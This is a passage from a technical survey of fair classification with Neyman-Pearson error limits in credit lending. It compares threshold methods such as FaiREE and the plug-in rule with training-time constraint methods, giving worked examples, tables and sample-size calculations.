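Suppose the bank sets the threshold for group $a$ at the $k_a$-th smallest score of its $n_a$ held-out good payers, and the threshold for group $b$ at the $k_b$-th smallest of $n_b$. If the scores vary continuously, the type II error of group $b$ follows a Beta distribution with parameters $k_b$ and $n_b-k_b+1$. Group $a$'s error is more than $\varepsilon$ below it exactly when at least $k_a$ of the $n_a$ scores lie in the lowest share $R_1^b-\varepsilon$ of the group's score distribution. This is the umbrella argument again, with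 a random limit in place of a fixed one:

$$P(R_1^b - R_1^a > \varepsilon) = E\left[\sum_{j=k_a}^{n_a}\binom{n_a}{j} q^j(1-q)^{n_a-j}\right], \qquad q = \max(R_1^b-\varepsilon,\,0).$$

Adding the probability of a gap in the other direction gives the exact probability that this pair of thresholds breaks the limit. Tied scores can only lower this probability. The calculation uses only the ranks, so it avoids the normal approximation that OP relies on. FaiREE keeps every pair whose probability is at most the tolerance, estimates the overall error of each, and chooses the pair with the lowest estimate.

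Some pair is sure to pass if each group has at least $\log(\delta/2)/\log(1-\varepsilon)$ held-out good payers, which is 36 for $\varepsilon=0.1$ and a tolerance $\delta$ of 5%. With only 36, however, the only pairs sure to pass refuse nearly all good payers or nearly none. A guarantee for pairs with type II errors near 50% requires about 190 good payers per group, as it does with OP.

A bank that picks one pair of thresholds out of thousands after seeing the data needs a guarantee that covers all the candidates at once, so the theorem for the chosen pair divides the tolerance by the number of candidates. For $\varepsilon=0.1$ and a total tolerance of 5%, pairs with type II errors near 50% then pass only if each group has roughly 1,200 good payers, compared with about 880 under the Dvoretzky-Kiefer-Wolfowitz inequality. FaiREE searches fewer pairs by using the formula for the fair Bayes-optimal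 classifier to match each threshold in one group with a single threshold in the other. This reduces computing time, but the match depends on the scores, so the correction still seems to have to cover the full set of pairs.

Li and colleagues compared FaiREE with FairBayes, a forerunner of the plug-in rule discussed below. The table shows results on simulated data with 1,000 cases, 60 features and several heavy-tailed distributions.

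| Limit on the gap | Average gap, FairBayes | 95th percentile, FairBayes | Accuracy, FairBayes | Average gap, FaiREE | 95th percentile, FaiREE | Accuracy, FaiREE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 points | 11.7 | 26.5 | 66.3% | 2.8 | 7.3 | 62.1% |
| 12 points | 14.9 | 29.7 | 65.6% | 4.6 | 11.5 | 65.7% |
| 16 points | 17.0 | 31.6 | 64.6% | 6.3 | 15.7 | 66.9% |

FairBayes exceeds the limit even on average. FaiREE's 95th percentile lies just under the limit in each row, which suggests that the experiments applied a 5% tolerance to each pair without dividing it among the pairs. If so, choosing among them did little harm here.

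The difference was smaller on the Adult data, census records of 45,222 people on which a model predicts whether someone earns more than $50,000. With sex as the protected attribute and a limit of 10 points, the 95th percentile of the gap was 9.0 points for FaiREE and 15.3 for FairBayes, and their accuracies were 84.6% and 84.7%. FaiREE can also enforce equalized odds, which requires 42 held-out cases in each combination of group and class at the same levels. On the Adult data, this barely reduced accuracy with a limit of 10 points, but with a limit of 7 points accuracy fell to 51.2%, probably because in many runs only extreme thresholds still passed the test.

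FaiREE limits the disparity under milder conditions than NP-EO. It needs only independent cases and enough good payers, with no held-out defaulters. Its accuracy theorem has a stricter condition than NP-EO, however, because the score must be close to the true repayment probability for every applicant. A score that only ranks applicants correctly is not enough, because the formula that pairs the thresholds treats the score as a probability.

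FaiREE's lack of a limit on type I error matters more to a bank. In the earlier two-group example, the most accurate rule with a gap of at most 10 points lends to 20% of all defaulters, twice what the NP-EO problem allowed, and FaiREE would approach that rule as its data grew. The bank could fix this by discarding every pair that has a threshold below OP's pivot for the group. The corrected tolerance covers any remaining pair, so the limits on type I error and on the gap would both hold at any sample size. However, the bank would need defaulters and many good payers in each group, and it would have OP's high refusal rate.

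### The plug-in rule and its missing theorem

A bank that trusts the formula for the fair Bayes-optimal classifier doesn't need to test thousands of pairs of cut-offs. Under equal opportunity, that formula sets both groups' cut-offs from a single number $t$, the weight on the gap. The plug-in rule of Zeng and colleagues first estimates each applicant's repayment probability with any model, then looks for the $t$ closest to zero at which the estimated gap is at most $\varepsilon$. The gap moves in only one direction as $t$ rises, so the search can halve the interval at each step.

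Zeng and colleagues prove that this form of rule is optimal when the bank knows the distributions, but they prove nothing about the rule a bank would fit to data. The rule estimates the gap by weighting approved applicants by their estimated repayment probabilities, instead of counting how many repaid. If the model overstates those probabilities in one group, the estimated gap will be wrong.

In their simulation, with 10,000 training cases and a limit of 10 percentage points on the equal opportunity gap, the average gap was 10.1 points, with a standard deviation of 2.3 across runs. Accuracy was 74.4%, against 74.5% for the best possible rule. Some of the spread comes from measuring the gap on only 5,000 test cases. Still, a method whose average gap is at the limit probably exceeds it in about half of the runs, much as an NP classifier does when its sample error just meets $\alpha$.

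Zeng, Cheng and Dobriban (2024) acknowledge in *Minimax Optimal Fair Classification with Bounded Demographic Disparity* that the earlier work did not study finite samples. They add an offset to the thresholds to handle cases where many applicants fall exactly on a cut-off, and prove that the new method, FairBayes-DDP+, attains the fastest possible rate of convergence. The theory covers only demographic parity, and the method meets the disparity limit only asymptotically. On the Adult data with a limit of 10 points, the gap in acceptance rates averaged 9.6 points over 1,000 repetitions, with a standard deviation of 0.3. If the results are roughly normal, about one run in eleven exceeded the limit.

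### What a finite-sample guarantee costs

Hou and Zhang (2024), in *Finite-Sample and Distribution-Free Fair Classification*, keep the one-dimensional search but measure the gap by counting outcomes on held-out data. They require the measured gap to be at most $\varepsilon - m$, where the safety margin $m$ shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the population gap is then at most $\varepsilon$. This holds for any model and any distribution, provided that $\varepsilon$ is at least about $2m$ and that ties at the cut-off have probability zero.

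Hou and Zhang's margin is far too large to use in its current form. For equal opportunity with a 5% tolerance and $n$ held-out good payers in each group, it is about $378/\sqrt n$, so a limit of 10 points would require some 57 million good payers per group. They say they did not look for the smallest margin. Where each group's rule is a threshold on a score, the Dvoretzky-Kiefer-Wolfowitz inequality gives a margin of about $3/\sqrt n$, and 3,500 good payers per group are enough for the same limit.

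The more lasting result concerns accuracy. Let $\lambda$ be the price on the gap at the best fair rule, the number of points of overall error that one more point of permitted gap would save. Under conditions on how many applicants lie near the cut-offs, and if the unconstrained rule's gap is not too close to $\varepsilon$, the excess of the overall error over that of the best fair rule is at most a constant times

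$$\lambda\, m \;+\; e_\eta^{\,1+\gamma} \;+\; (\lambda\, e_\phi)^{1+\gamma}.$$

Here $e_\eta$ is the largest error in the estimated repayment probabilities, $e_\phi$ is the largest error in the estimated adjustment for group membership, and $\gamma$ is larger when fewer applicants lie near the cut-off. The term $\lambda m$ is the accuracy lost to the guarantee. A bank that must keep the gap below $\varepsilon$ with high probability has to aim for $\varepsilon - m$, and it loses accuracy at a rate of $\lambda$ as it lowers its target. If the most accurate classifier is comfortably within the limit, $\lambda$ is zero and the only remaining loss comes from estimating the repayment probabilities. Hou and Zhang also prove that no method with the same guarantee can do better for all distributions, except by logarithmic factors.

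### The price of not knowing the group

A law or contract may forbid a bank from using an applicant's group when making a decision, even if the bank may use group membership to train the model. Hou and Zhang mention the US Supreme Court's ban on the use of race in college admissions.

When the bank knows each applicant's group, $\lambda$ stays below 1. By the formula for equal opportunity given earlier, the favoured group's cut-off reaches 1 when $\lambda$ equals the share of all applicants who are both in that group and good payers. The bank then refuses practically everyone in the group, so no gap in the group's favour can remain and $\lambda$ never has to go higher.

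A bank that does not know an applicant's group has to estimate it from other features. Hou and Zhang show that the accuracy lost per unit of tightening in the fairness limit $\varepsilon$ can then be as high as the order of $1/\varepsilon$, so it can grow without bound as $\varepsilon$ approaches zero. The safety margin and each error in guessing the group then reduce accuracy correspondingly more.

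A constructed example shows how this happens. Suppose that 240 of 1,000 applicants have savings, and that 220 of those would repay. The 20 savers who would default are split evenly between groups $a$ and $b$. Of the 760 applicants without savings, 180 would repay. The most accurate rule lends only to savers and is wrong for 20% of applicants. Each group contains 200 good payers, of whom 120 have savings in group $a$ and 100 in group $b$. The rule therefore refuses 40% of good payers in group $a$ and 50% in group $b$.

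| Largest gap allowed | Lowest overall error, group known | Lowest overall error, group unknown |
|---|---|---|
| 10 points or more | 20.0% | 20.0% |
| 5 points | 20.9% | 30.0% |
| 1 point | 21.7% | 38.0% |

A bank that knows the group can halve the gap to 5 points by refusing one in twelve of the savers in group $a$. If the bank doesn't know the group, any change in how it treats savers affects both groups. The gap is then always 10 points times the difference between the approval rates of savers and non-savers, so to halve the gap the bank has to halve that difference. Refusing half of all savers at random does this with the least added error. It adds 2 points of error for each point by which the gap shrinks, compared with less than 0.2 when the bank knows the group.

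A bank also can't sensibly make the limit $\varepsilon$ as small as it likes. If $\varepsilon$ is smaller, up to constants, than the sampling error plus the error from misjudging which group a feature favours, then for some distributions every method that guarantees the limit performs much worse than the best fair rule. Better data on who belongs to which group makes smaller limits sensible, so a bank has good reason to record the group attribute even if it wants to make decisions without it.

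### Equal error rates among decided cases

Some methods let the bank put off a decision, for instance to ask an applicant for more documents. They can then guarantee low error rates even when the model separates the classes poorly, but only among the cases that the bank decides.

*A Burden Shared is a Burden Halved* (Rava, Sun and colleagues, 2021; published in the *Journal of the American Statistical Association* in 2026) limits the false selection rate in each group. For refusals, this is the expected share of refused applicants who would have repaid, whereas equal opportunity concerns the share of good payers who are refused. The two measures can differ widely when default is more common in one group. For example, if 800 of 1,000 applicants would repay in group $a$ and 500 of 1,000 in group $b$, a bank with the same type I and type II errors in both groups would have a larger share of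 mistaken refusals among its refusals in group $a$.

| | Group $a$ | Group $b$ |
|---|---|---|
| Good payers whom the bank refuses (type II error) | 20% | 20% |
| Defaulters to whom the bank lends (type I error) | 10% | 10% |
| Share of approvals that go to defaulters | 3.0% | 11.1% |
| Share of refusals that hit good payers | 47.1% | 18.2% |

The bank satisfies equalized odds, and therefore equal opportunity. Yet a refusal is more than twice as likely to be a mistake in group $a$ as in group $b$, and a loan is more than three times as likely to go to a defaulter in group $b$ as in group $a$. To bring the share of defaulters among group $b$'s approved borrowers down to 3% without refusing more good payers, the bank would have to lend to only 2.5% of that group's defaulters.

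FASI, a method by Rava and colleagues, converts each new applicant's score into an R-value, which estimates the false selection rate the bank would have in that applicant's group if it set the threshold at that score. Suppose the bank holds out 999 past applicants from the group, and 19 of them scored no higher than the new applicant but repaid. The estimated share of such cases is $(19+1)/(999+1)$, or 2%. If 10% of the group's new applicants score this low, the R-value is 2% divided by 10%, or 20%. A bank with a target of 25% refuses the applicant, and one with a target of 10% postpones the decision. The method needs a batch of new applicants, and a modified formula helps when the batch is small.

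The guarantee requires only that past and future cases be exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. At any sample size, the false selection rate in each group is at most the target times a factor close to 1, which reflects chance differences between the held-out and the new cases. A more conservative R-value removes the factor but leaves more cases undecided. The bound applies to an average over samples, so the proportion of false selections in a single batch may exceed it. An NP limit, by contrast, holds with high probability for the classifier the bank uses. The theorem caps the rates but does not guarantee that they are equal across groups. Rava and colleagues argue that they will be equal because the best rule reaches the cap in every group, but they establish this only in an idealised setting.

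They illustrate the method on COMPAS, the criminal defendant records from the first section. With a common threshold and a target of 25%, the overall share of mistakes among people labelled as likely reoffenders was close to the target, but the shares for individual racial groups were far from it. FASI brought every group's share to about 25%. In a simulated mortgage example with a target of 10%, half of the men defaulted and the share of women who did ranged from 15% to 85%. The gaps between the groups were wider when the model left out sex than when it included it.

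Rava and colleagues prefer a single cut-off on R-values over separate score thresholds because separate thresholds may look like discrimination. But the bank calculates an applicant's R-value from the applicant's own group, so the single cut-off amounts to a different score threshold for each group. Their criterion also allows the bank to decide most cases in one group and postpone most cases in the other.

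Sun and Xia (2025), in *A Unified Framework for Large-Scale Classification*, object that FASI's control is only approximate and offer an exact version that also handles more than two classes. Their method gives every case a preliminary label, then computes a p-value for each new case, roughly the share of wrongly labeled held-out cases that scored at least as high. If $N$ new cases have preliminary labels and a share $\hat\theta$ of such labels was wrong on the held-out data, then keeping the $l$ cases with the smallest p-values should let through about $\hat\theta N p_{(l)}$ mistakes, where $p_{(l)}$ is the largest p-value among them. The method keeps as many labels as it can while this estimate divided by $l$ stays within the target, and leaves the other cases undecided. The "groups" in the paper are sets of class labels, not social groups. To set a limit for each social group, a bank could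 run the procedure separately in each, using that group's own held-out data.

### Limiting both errors within the true classes

A low false selection rate does not protect the good payers in a group where most people default. Suppose a group has 900 defaulters and 100 good payers, and the bank refuses 800 of the defaulters and 40 of the good payers, approves 10 good payers and postpones the rest. Fewer than 5% of its refusals and none of its approvals are mistakes, but it has refused four out of five good payers who received a decision.

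*Neyman-Pearson Classification with Indecisions* limits error rates calculated only over cases that get a decision. In lending, the selective type I error is the share approved among defaulters who get a decision, and the selective type II error is the share refused among good payers who get one. The user sets a limit for each, and the method tries to leave as few cases undecided as possible. It is not a fairness method and does not use a protected attribute.

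If the distributions are known, the best rule approves applicants whose likelihood ratio is above an upper cut-off, refuses those below a lower one and postpones the rest. In the worked example from the first section, a bank that postpones the decision for scores between 0.6 and 1.4 can keep both errors at 10% while leaving only 19% of applicants undecided. It could not keep both errors at 10% if it decided every case.

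The method tries all pairs of cut-offs on the held-out scores. For each pair, it counts the decisions and mistakes within each class and accepts the pair if the mistakes are few enough. Trying so many pairs would normally require a correction like the one in FaiREE. The paper shows that the correction is unnecessary because, within each class, a single sequence of coin tosses covers all pairs that break the limit. If any of these pairs passes the check, the sequence must cross a certain line, and the probability of a crossing is easy to compute exactly. The method then combines all accepted pairs by taking the highest lower cut-off and the lowest upper one, and the combined rule also passes the check. Both selective errors are within their limits with probability at least $1-\delta$, at any sample size and for any score. Like the NP constraint, this guarantee still holds if the share of defaulters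 changes.

The drawback is that the method leaves many cases undecided. On simulated data with the same separation as the worked example, 10% error limits and 500 held-out cases per class, it left 42.2% undecided, more than twice the 19.4% that the best rule would leave. Across all settings of that simulation, it broke a limit in at most 0.5% of runs, well below the 5% tolerance, so it is quite cautious. A competing method that held the empirical errors at 10% left fewer cases undecided but broke at least one limit in 49.5% to 77.3% of runs.

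On COMPAS, with 4,000 held-out cases, the share of undecided defendants depended heavily on the limits:

| Limit on both selective errors | Defendants left undecided |
|---|---|
| 30% | 35.5% |
| 25% | 64.0% |
| 20% | 95.8% |

With the limit at 20%, the method made no decisions in 570 of 1,000 random splits of the data. COMPAS scores and prior records apparently don't separate the classes well enough for stricter limits.

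A bank could run the procedure in each social group, with half the tolerance for each. Both groups' selective type II errors would then be at most the chosen limit, so they could not differ by more than that limit, just as OP incidentally limits the difference in type I errors. This would be weaker protection than equal opportunity, which counts every good payer. A group whose good payers mostly wait for a decision could have a low selective error and still receive few loans.

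## Can the limits be enforced during training instead?

A threshold method moves the cut-offs but keeps the model's ranking of applicants, so it cannot fix a poor ranking. A bank can instead build the limits into training, which may produce a better ranking and a model that does not need to know an applicant's group when it decides. The guarantees are weaker, because training methods usually keep the population error rates near the limits but not reliably below them.

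### A price on each broken limit

Let $\theta$ stand for the parameters of a model that approves applicants with a positive score. With the NP constraint alone, training means choosing $\theta$ to minimise the empirical type II error $\hat R_1(\theta)$ subject to $\hat R_0(\theta) \le \alpha$. The Lagrangian of this problem charges a price $\lambda \ge 0$ for exceeding the limit:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta, \lambda) = \hat R_1(\theta) + \lambda\bigl(\hat R_0(\theta) - \alpha\bigr).$$

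We can treat this as a game in which one player picks $\theta$ to make $\mathcal{L}$ small and the other picks $\lambda$ to make it large. If the model breaks the limit, the second player can make $\mathcal{L}$ arbitrarily large by raising $\lambda$. If the model keeps the limit, the largest value the second player can reach is the type II error. The first player therefore does best by solving the constrained problem.

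In practice the players take turns. The bank fits a model with the current penalty on type I errors, then raises the penalty if the type I error is above $\alpha$ and lowers it if the error is below. Each fit is an ordinary cost-sensitive problem. In the worked example from the first section, with a 5% limit, a penalty of 2 leads to a type I error of 8.9%, so the bank raises the penalty. A penalty of 6 leads to 2.9%, so the bank lowers it. The penalty settles at 3.6, the likelihood ratio at the best threshold.

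This training process doesn't always settle. Suppose the bank has only two rules, a lenient one with a type I error of 10% and a type II error of 20%, and a strict one with 2% and 50%. With a 5% limit on type I error, the model player prefers the lenient rule when the penalty weight is below 3.75 and the strict rule when it is above, so the weight goes up and down forever. Cotter, Jiang and Sridharan (2019), in *Two-Player Games for Efficient Non-Convex Constrained Optimization*, warn that the Lagrangian method can fail in this way for models such as neural networks, whose training problem is not convex. Randomly mixing the two rules solves the problem. If the bank uses the lenient rule for a random 37.5% of applicants and the strict rule for the rest, its type I error is exactly 5% and its type II error is 38.75%.

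### Why error counts are hard to train on

Most models learn by gradient descent, which changes the parameters in small steps in the direction that lowers the objective. An error count is a step function of the parameters that changes only when somebody's score crosses zero. Everywhere else its slope is zero, so it gives gradient descent no direction to follow.

The usual remedy is a smooth surrogate, but the surrogate changes the limit. The hinge loss, here $\max(0, 1+f)$ for a defaulter with score $f$, makes the limit stricter, as it did for Rigollet and Tong. If 10% of defaulters score $-0.5$ and the others score below $-1$, the average hinge loss is 5%, even though the bank has refused all of them. A sigmoid, which rises smoothly from 0 to 1, can make the limit looser. If 10% of defaulters score just above zero and the others far below, the sigmoid average is about 5% while the type I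 error is 10%.

### Support vector machines under an NP limit

A support vector machine (SVM) separates two classes by the widest margin it can, with a penalty for each training case inside the margin or on the wrong side. Davenport, Baraniuk and Scott (2010), in *Tuning Support Vector Machines for Minimax and Neyman-Pearson Classification*, gave the two classes separate penalties and searched for the pair that met an NP limit. They wrote the problem with both penalty parameters between 0 and 1, so a regular grid could cover their full range. The grid had 125,000 combinations, with 50 values for each penalty parameter and 50 for the width of the kernel, which controls how intricate the boundary can be. The method estimates both error rates for each combination by five-fold cross-validation, then picks the one with the lowest estimated type II error among those whose estimated type I error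 is within the limit.

With so many candidates, some get low error estimates by luck. Davenport and colleagues measured this effect while using the same search to minimise the larger of the two error rates. On all 11 benchmark data sets, the estimate for the chosen combination was too low, by 1 to 17 percentage points. They reduced the problem by averaging each estimate with its neighbours in the grid, reasoning that the true error rates change smoothly with the parameters.

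SVMs tuned in this way clearly beat an ordinary SVM with a shifted threshold in the NP tests. The full search took about 50 times as long as training the ordinary SVM, but a search that varied one parameter at a time took about as long as the ordinary SVM and performed nearly as well as the full search. By the Neyman-Pearson lemma, shifting the threshold would have been enough if the ordinary SVM had ranked cases by likelihood ratio. It probably doesn't, because it learns one boundary and its scores mean less far from that boundary.

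Davenport and colleagues compared methods by the score $\max(R_0 - \alpha, 0)/\alpha + R_1$, which penalizes small violations only lightly. With a 10% limit, a classifier with a type I error of 11% that refuses 20% of good payers (its type II error) gets a better score than one that stays within the limit but refuses 35%. Their results therefore rank the methods but don't show how often each one breaks the limit.

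Gasso and colleagues (2011) trained on the NP problem with a ramp loss, a hinge loss with a ceiling that limits how much one badly misclassified defaulter can add to the total. This loss follows the error count more closely than the hinge loss does, but it makes the problem non-convex, so training can stop at a poor solution. They gave a batch algorithm that works on the whole data set and an online one that takes a gradient step on a few cases at a time. Eban and colleagues (2017) kept the hinge loss and used stochastic gradients to update the model and the Lagrange multiplier together.

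### Reducing fairness to weighted training

Group limits enter the Lagrangian in the same way, each with its own multiplier. In *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification*, Agarwal, Beygelzimer and colleagues (2018) observed that the model player's task is then an ordinary weighted classification problem, which existing software can solve. Suppose the bank minimises the overall error plus $t$ times the gap $R_1^b - R_1^a$. With $\pi_{a1}$ and $\pi_{b1}$ again the shares of applicants who are good payers in each group, the Lagrangian adds up the following penalties.

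| Mistake | Cost |
|---|---|
| Loan to a defaulter, either group | $1$ |
| Refusal of a good payer in group $a$ | $1 - t/\pi_{a1}$ |
| Refusal of a good payer in group $b$ | $1 + t/\pi_{b1}$ |

If good payers in each group make up a quarter of all applicants and $t$ is 0.05, refusing a good payer has a weight of 0.8 in one group and 1.2 in the other. With unlimited data and a model that can use the group, minimising the weighted error gives exactly the cut-offs of the fair Bayes-optimal rule for equal opportunity.

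The algorithm starts with equal penalties on all the limits. In each round it trains a classifier on the weighted data, then scales up the penalties on the limits that classifier breaks, keeping the total penalty below a cap $B$. It stops when neither player could gain more than a small amount $\nu$ by deviating from its average play. For each decision, the bank draws one classifier at random from all those trained along the way. An NP limit could be added as another constraint.

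With high probability, the classifier's overall error is within order $1/\sqrt n$ of that of the best randomised classifier that the chosen family allows. The classifier may exceed each limit by order $1/\sqrt{n_j}$, where $n_j$ is the number of training cases in the smallest group that the limit involves. The constants in both bounds grow with the richness of the family. The limits are also loosened on the training sample so that they don't rule out the best classifier, an approach Cannon and colleagues used for the NP problem.

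The theorem on running time is very pessimistic. For demographic parity with two groups, its upper bound is about 10 billion rounds if the optimisation may add about one percentage point to the error and one to the gap. However, the algorithm measures its progress and can stop as soon as it is close enough.

Agarwal and colleagues tested their method on four data sets of 7,918 to 60,420 people, using logistic regression and boosted trees, with limits on the gap ranging from 0.1 to 10 percentage points. On new data it matched or beat the threshold adjustment of Hardt and colleagues, within statistical uncertainty. Threshold adjustment brought the disparity to practically zero, but its error was sometimes higher than their method's at a similar disparity. All the methods had access to the protected attribute when making decisions, so the experiment doesn't show how well the method works without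 it.

The reductions method is still in use, and *BiMi Sheets* (2025), a set of standardised descriptions of bias mitigation methods, covers the version in the Python package Fairlearn. That version works with any learner that can be fitted and then used to predict. With this method, the bank has to retrain for every limit it tries, while a threshold method only needs a new search over cut-offs. Zeng and colleagues shorten the training for a single gap limit by deriving the group costs from their formula for the optimal rule. They also get the same effect by changing how often each combination of group and outcome appears in the training data.

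### Keeping the true count for the price

Agarwal and colleagues assume a learner that solves each weighted problem well. The surrogate problem returns for neural networks trained by gradient descent. In *Optimization with Non-Differentiable Constraints* (2018), Cotter, Jiang and colleagues noticed that only the model player needs gradients. The multiplier player can check whether the model breaks the limit by counting errors. In their method, the model player minimises a Lagrangian with hinge losses, while the multiplier player responds to the true error counts. If the hinge loss overstates the errors, the multiplier player lowers the multiplier again.

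They apply this to any limit on a weighted sum of approval and refusal rates in chosen sets of people, which they call a rate constraint. Limits on the type I error, the type II disparity and the acceptance rate are all rate constraints. So are limits on churn, the share of decisions that differ from those of the model being replaced, which can be measured without outcome labels. The NP-EO problem has three rate constraints, one on $R_0$ and one on the type II disparity in each direction.

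The theory again produces a random mixture of models. Cotter and colleagues prove that a linear program can reduce the mixture to at most $m+1$ models for $m$ constraints, so NP-EO would need at most four. The mixture nearly satisfies the true limits, and its loss is nearly as low as that of the best model satisfying the stricter hinge limits. Both guarantees are for the training data and assume near-perfect optimisation in each round.

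One experiment predicted which customers would sign up for a bank product, and limited the gap between each of five age groups' acceptance rates and the overall rate to 2 percentage points. When both players used hinge losses, the last model from training predicted "no" for everyone. This left no gap between groups, but the model was wrong for 11.4% of customers, compared with 9.4% without any limit. When the player that sets the penalties used true counts instead, the last model met the limit on test data with an error of 9.5%.

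### Equalising average scores

Donini, Oneto and colleagues (2018), in *Empirical Risk Minimization Under Fairness Constraints*, chose a simpler surrogate. They use a convex loss for accuracy and a linear one for the fairness limit, so that the limit compares the average scores of good payers in the two groups. For a linear score with weights $w$ and no tolerated gap, the limit becomes

$$\langle w, u \rangle = 0,$$

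where $u$ is the difference between the average features of good payers in the two groups. The survey *Fairness in Machine Learning* (2020) derives a preprocessing step from this equation. The bank finds the feature $i$ with the largest difference, drops it, and replaces every other feature $x_j$ by $x_j - x_i u_j/u_i$. Suppose good payers in group $a$ average 5 on income and 4 on savings, and those in group $b$ average 3 on both. The new feature is savings minus half of income, and it averages 1.5 in both groups. Any linear model trained on it satisfies the limit, with no special software.

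Donini and colleagues support the method's consistency by proving bounds on error and unfairness, and they report that it compares favourably with other methods. But equal average scores don't imply equal refusal rates. In the two-group example of Fan and colleagues, good payers average 4 in both groups, so the linear limit is already met. A common threshold of 2.56 still leaves the 24-point gap in type II error described in the first section.

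### When adjusting thresholds afterwards is not enough

*Learning Non-Discriminatory Predictors* (Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues, 2017) gives an example in which correcting a finished classifier fails badly. Suppose half of all applicants would repay, 90% of good payers belong to group $b$ and 90% of defaulters to group $a$. In both groups, 80% of good payers and 20% of defaulters have savings. The most accurate rule ignores savings, lends to everybody in group $b$ and refuses everybody in group $a$. It is wrong for 10% of applicants. A correction based only on this decision and the group can't distinguish between members of the same group, so it can equalise error rates only by deciding at random, which is wrong half the time. Lending only to applicants with savings also satisfies equalized odds and is wrong for 20%.

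The correction fails here because the score has been discarded. A good model would give savers a repayment probability of 97% in group $b$ and 31% in group $a$, and non-savers 69% and 3%. Cut-offs of 80% for group $b$ and 20% for group $a$ would then select exactly the savers. Woodworth and colleagues accept that correcting a near-perfect probability estimate is optimal, but no finite sample guarantees such an estimate. They show that correcting scores can also fail if the model has to be simple. A linear model limited to one feature would choose group membership here, so everyone in a group would get the same score and no threshold could separate savers from non-savers. A model trained under the fairness limit would choose savings instead.

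Threshold adjustment therefore works well when the model is flexible and well fitted, while training under the limits works better when the model must stay simple, but is also harder. Woodworth and colleagues prove that no efficient algorithm can always find a nearly best linear score with nearly equal error rates, assuming that a certain problem about random logical formulas is hard. They suggest requiring only a condition on the covariances between score, group and outcome. For linear scores and squared loss, correcting the best unconstrained score then works as well as training under the limit.

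### Limits that hold only on the training data

The table shows another experiment by Cotter and colleagues that set equal opportunity limits for four groups in the COMPAS records. They trained a small neural network on 4,320 defendants. The violation is the number of percentage points by which the worst group exceeded its limit.

| Method | Test error | Violation, training data | Violation, validation data | Violation, test data |
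|---|---|---|---|---|
| No limits | 31.1% | 11.5 | 21.4 | 10.8 |
| Hinge losses for both players, last model | 32.3% | 12.8 | 19.7 | 10.0 |
| Hinge losses for both players, small mixture | 36.8% | 0.0 | 4.0 | 2.8 |
| True counts for the price, last model | 31.6% | 4.1 | 11.5 | 4.8 |
| True counts for the price, small mixture | 31.7% | 0.0 | 8.5 | 1.1 |

Both mixtures meet the limits on the training data and break them on new data. The linear program picks a mixture that only just satisfies the limits in training, which leaves no margin for sampling error, as with a classifier whose empirical type I error just meets $\alpha$. The validation and test figures for the same model differ by up to 11 points. With 612 and 1,225 defendants divided among groups, the measured violations are too noisy to rank the methods closely. In a similar test on the Adult data, a mixture trained with true counts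 violated the limits by 1.8 points in training and 5.6 on test data, the same as a model trained without limits.

Enforcing the limits during training requires a wider safety margin than setting thresholds does, because training searches a much larger set of rules. Woodworth and colleagues prove that even when training enforces a limit on the sample, the disparity in the population can grow with the size of that set. With a million rules and about 100 people in the smallest combination of group and outcome, the population gap is at least 9 points in half of all samples for some distribution.

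Their solution is to train under the limits on one half of the data and correct the result on the other half, using only the decision and the group. The remaining disparity has a bound of order $1/\sqrt{n_j}$ that doesn't depend on how flexible the model is. If training leaves a gap of 5 points, removing it adds at most 5 points of error. The same two-step approach suits an NP limit. A bank can train its score in any of these ways, then run the umbrella algorithm or OP on held-out cases.

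### When the bank doesn't know the group

OP and the correction step of Woodworth and colleagues need each applicant's group at decision time. The reductions method and rate constraints need it only in training, where it affects the weights on the training cases but need not be a feature of the model. No training method avoids the accuracy lost by deciding without the group, as in the savings example from the previous section.

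To protect privacy, even the training data sometimes contain only a deliberately scrambled version of each person's group. *Fair Learning with Private Demographic Data* (2020) trains with the reductions method on the scrambled groups and then corrects the result on fresh data. The paper shows that the threshold adjustment of Hardt and colleagues fails when applied naively to scrambled groups, so the correction has to account for the scrambling.

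A bank that records the group but may not use it in decisions can still check its models on held-out data. It might train 20 models with different penalties on the gap, measure each one's gap on that data, and keep only those far enough below the limit. By a standard concentration bound, with 10,000 held-out good payers in each group and a 5% tolerance for error, the measured gap must be at least 3.8 points below the limit. With 1,000 per group, the required margin is 12 points, so no model could pass a 10-point limit.

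## What do the limits cost, and who bears the cost?

A limit on type I error protects the bank but harms the good payers it refuses. A limit on the gap in type II error protects good payers in the group that the bank refuses more often but harms good payers in the other group. Whether that trade is reasonable depends on how much the protected group gains, which is very little in the two-group example of Fan and colleagues.

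### Levelling down

In that example the fairness limit lowers group $b$'s type II error by 2.4 points and raises group $a$'s by 18.5. Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, call this levelling down, which means achieving fairness by making every group worse off or by bringing better-off groups down to the level of the worst. They trace it to the way the field measures fairness. If a criterion measures only how errors are spread between groups, it can only be used to spread them differently, even though the usual aim is to improve outcomes for disadvantaged people. They also find that researchers don't do the measurement and reporting that could justify levelling down in practice.

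One reply is to limit each group's error instead of the gap between the groups. The bank picks a cap $\beta$ and requires $R_1^a \le \beta$ and $R_1^b \le \beta$ in addition to the usual $R_0 \le \alpha$. Refusing more people in group $a$ then has no value in itself, so the bank does it only where it frees some of the type I allowance for group $b$. The table compares the best rules under a 10% limit on overall type I error.

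| Additional limit | Type II error, group $a$ | Type II error, group $b$ | Type II error, overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.8% | 33.6% | 18.2% |
| At most 32% in each group | 6.4% | 32.0% | 19.2% |
| Gap of at most 10 points | 21.2% | 31.2% | 26.2% |

Compared with the gap limit, the cap gives group $b$ two thirds of the gain and group $a$ about a fifth of the loss.

But caps can conflict with the type I limit, and they do so early when one group's scores are noisy. Let $r_s(\beta)$ be the smallest type I error at which group $s$ can have a type II error of $\beta$. The limits are compatible only if

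$$p_{a|0}\, r_a(\beta) + p_{b|0}\, r_b(\beta) \le \alpha.$$

To refuse at most 25% of the good payers in group $b$, the bank would have to lend to 25.5% of that group's defaulters, and its overall type I error would be at least 12.8%. If that error is limited to 10%, the cap on refusals can't go below about 31.2%. Sampling error raises this minimum. With 200 held-out good payers in group $b$, a bank that wants to be 95% sure of keeping a 32% cap may refuse only about 53 of them, or 26.5%. That requires a type I error of about 24% in group $b$, but the 10% limit allows at most 20% there, even if the bank refuses everybody in group $a$.

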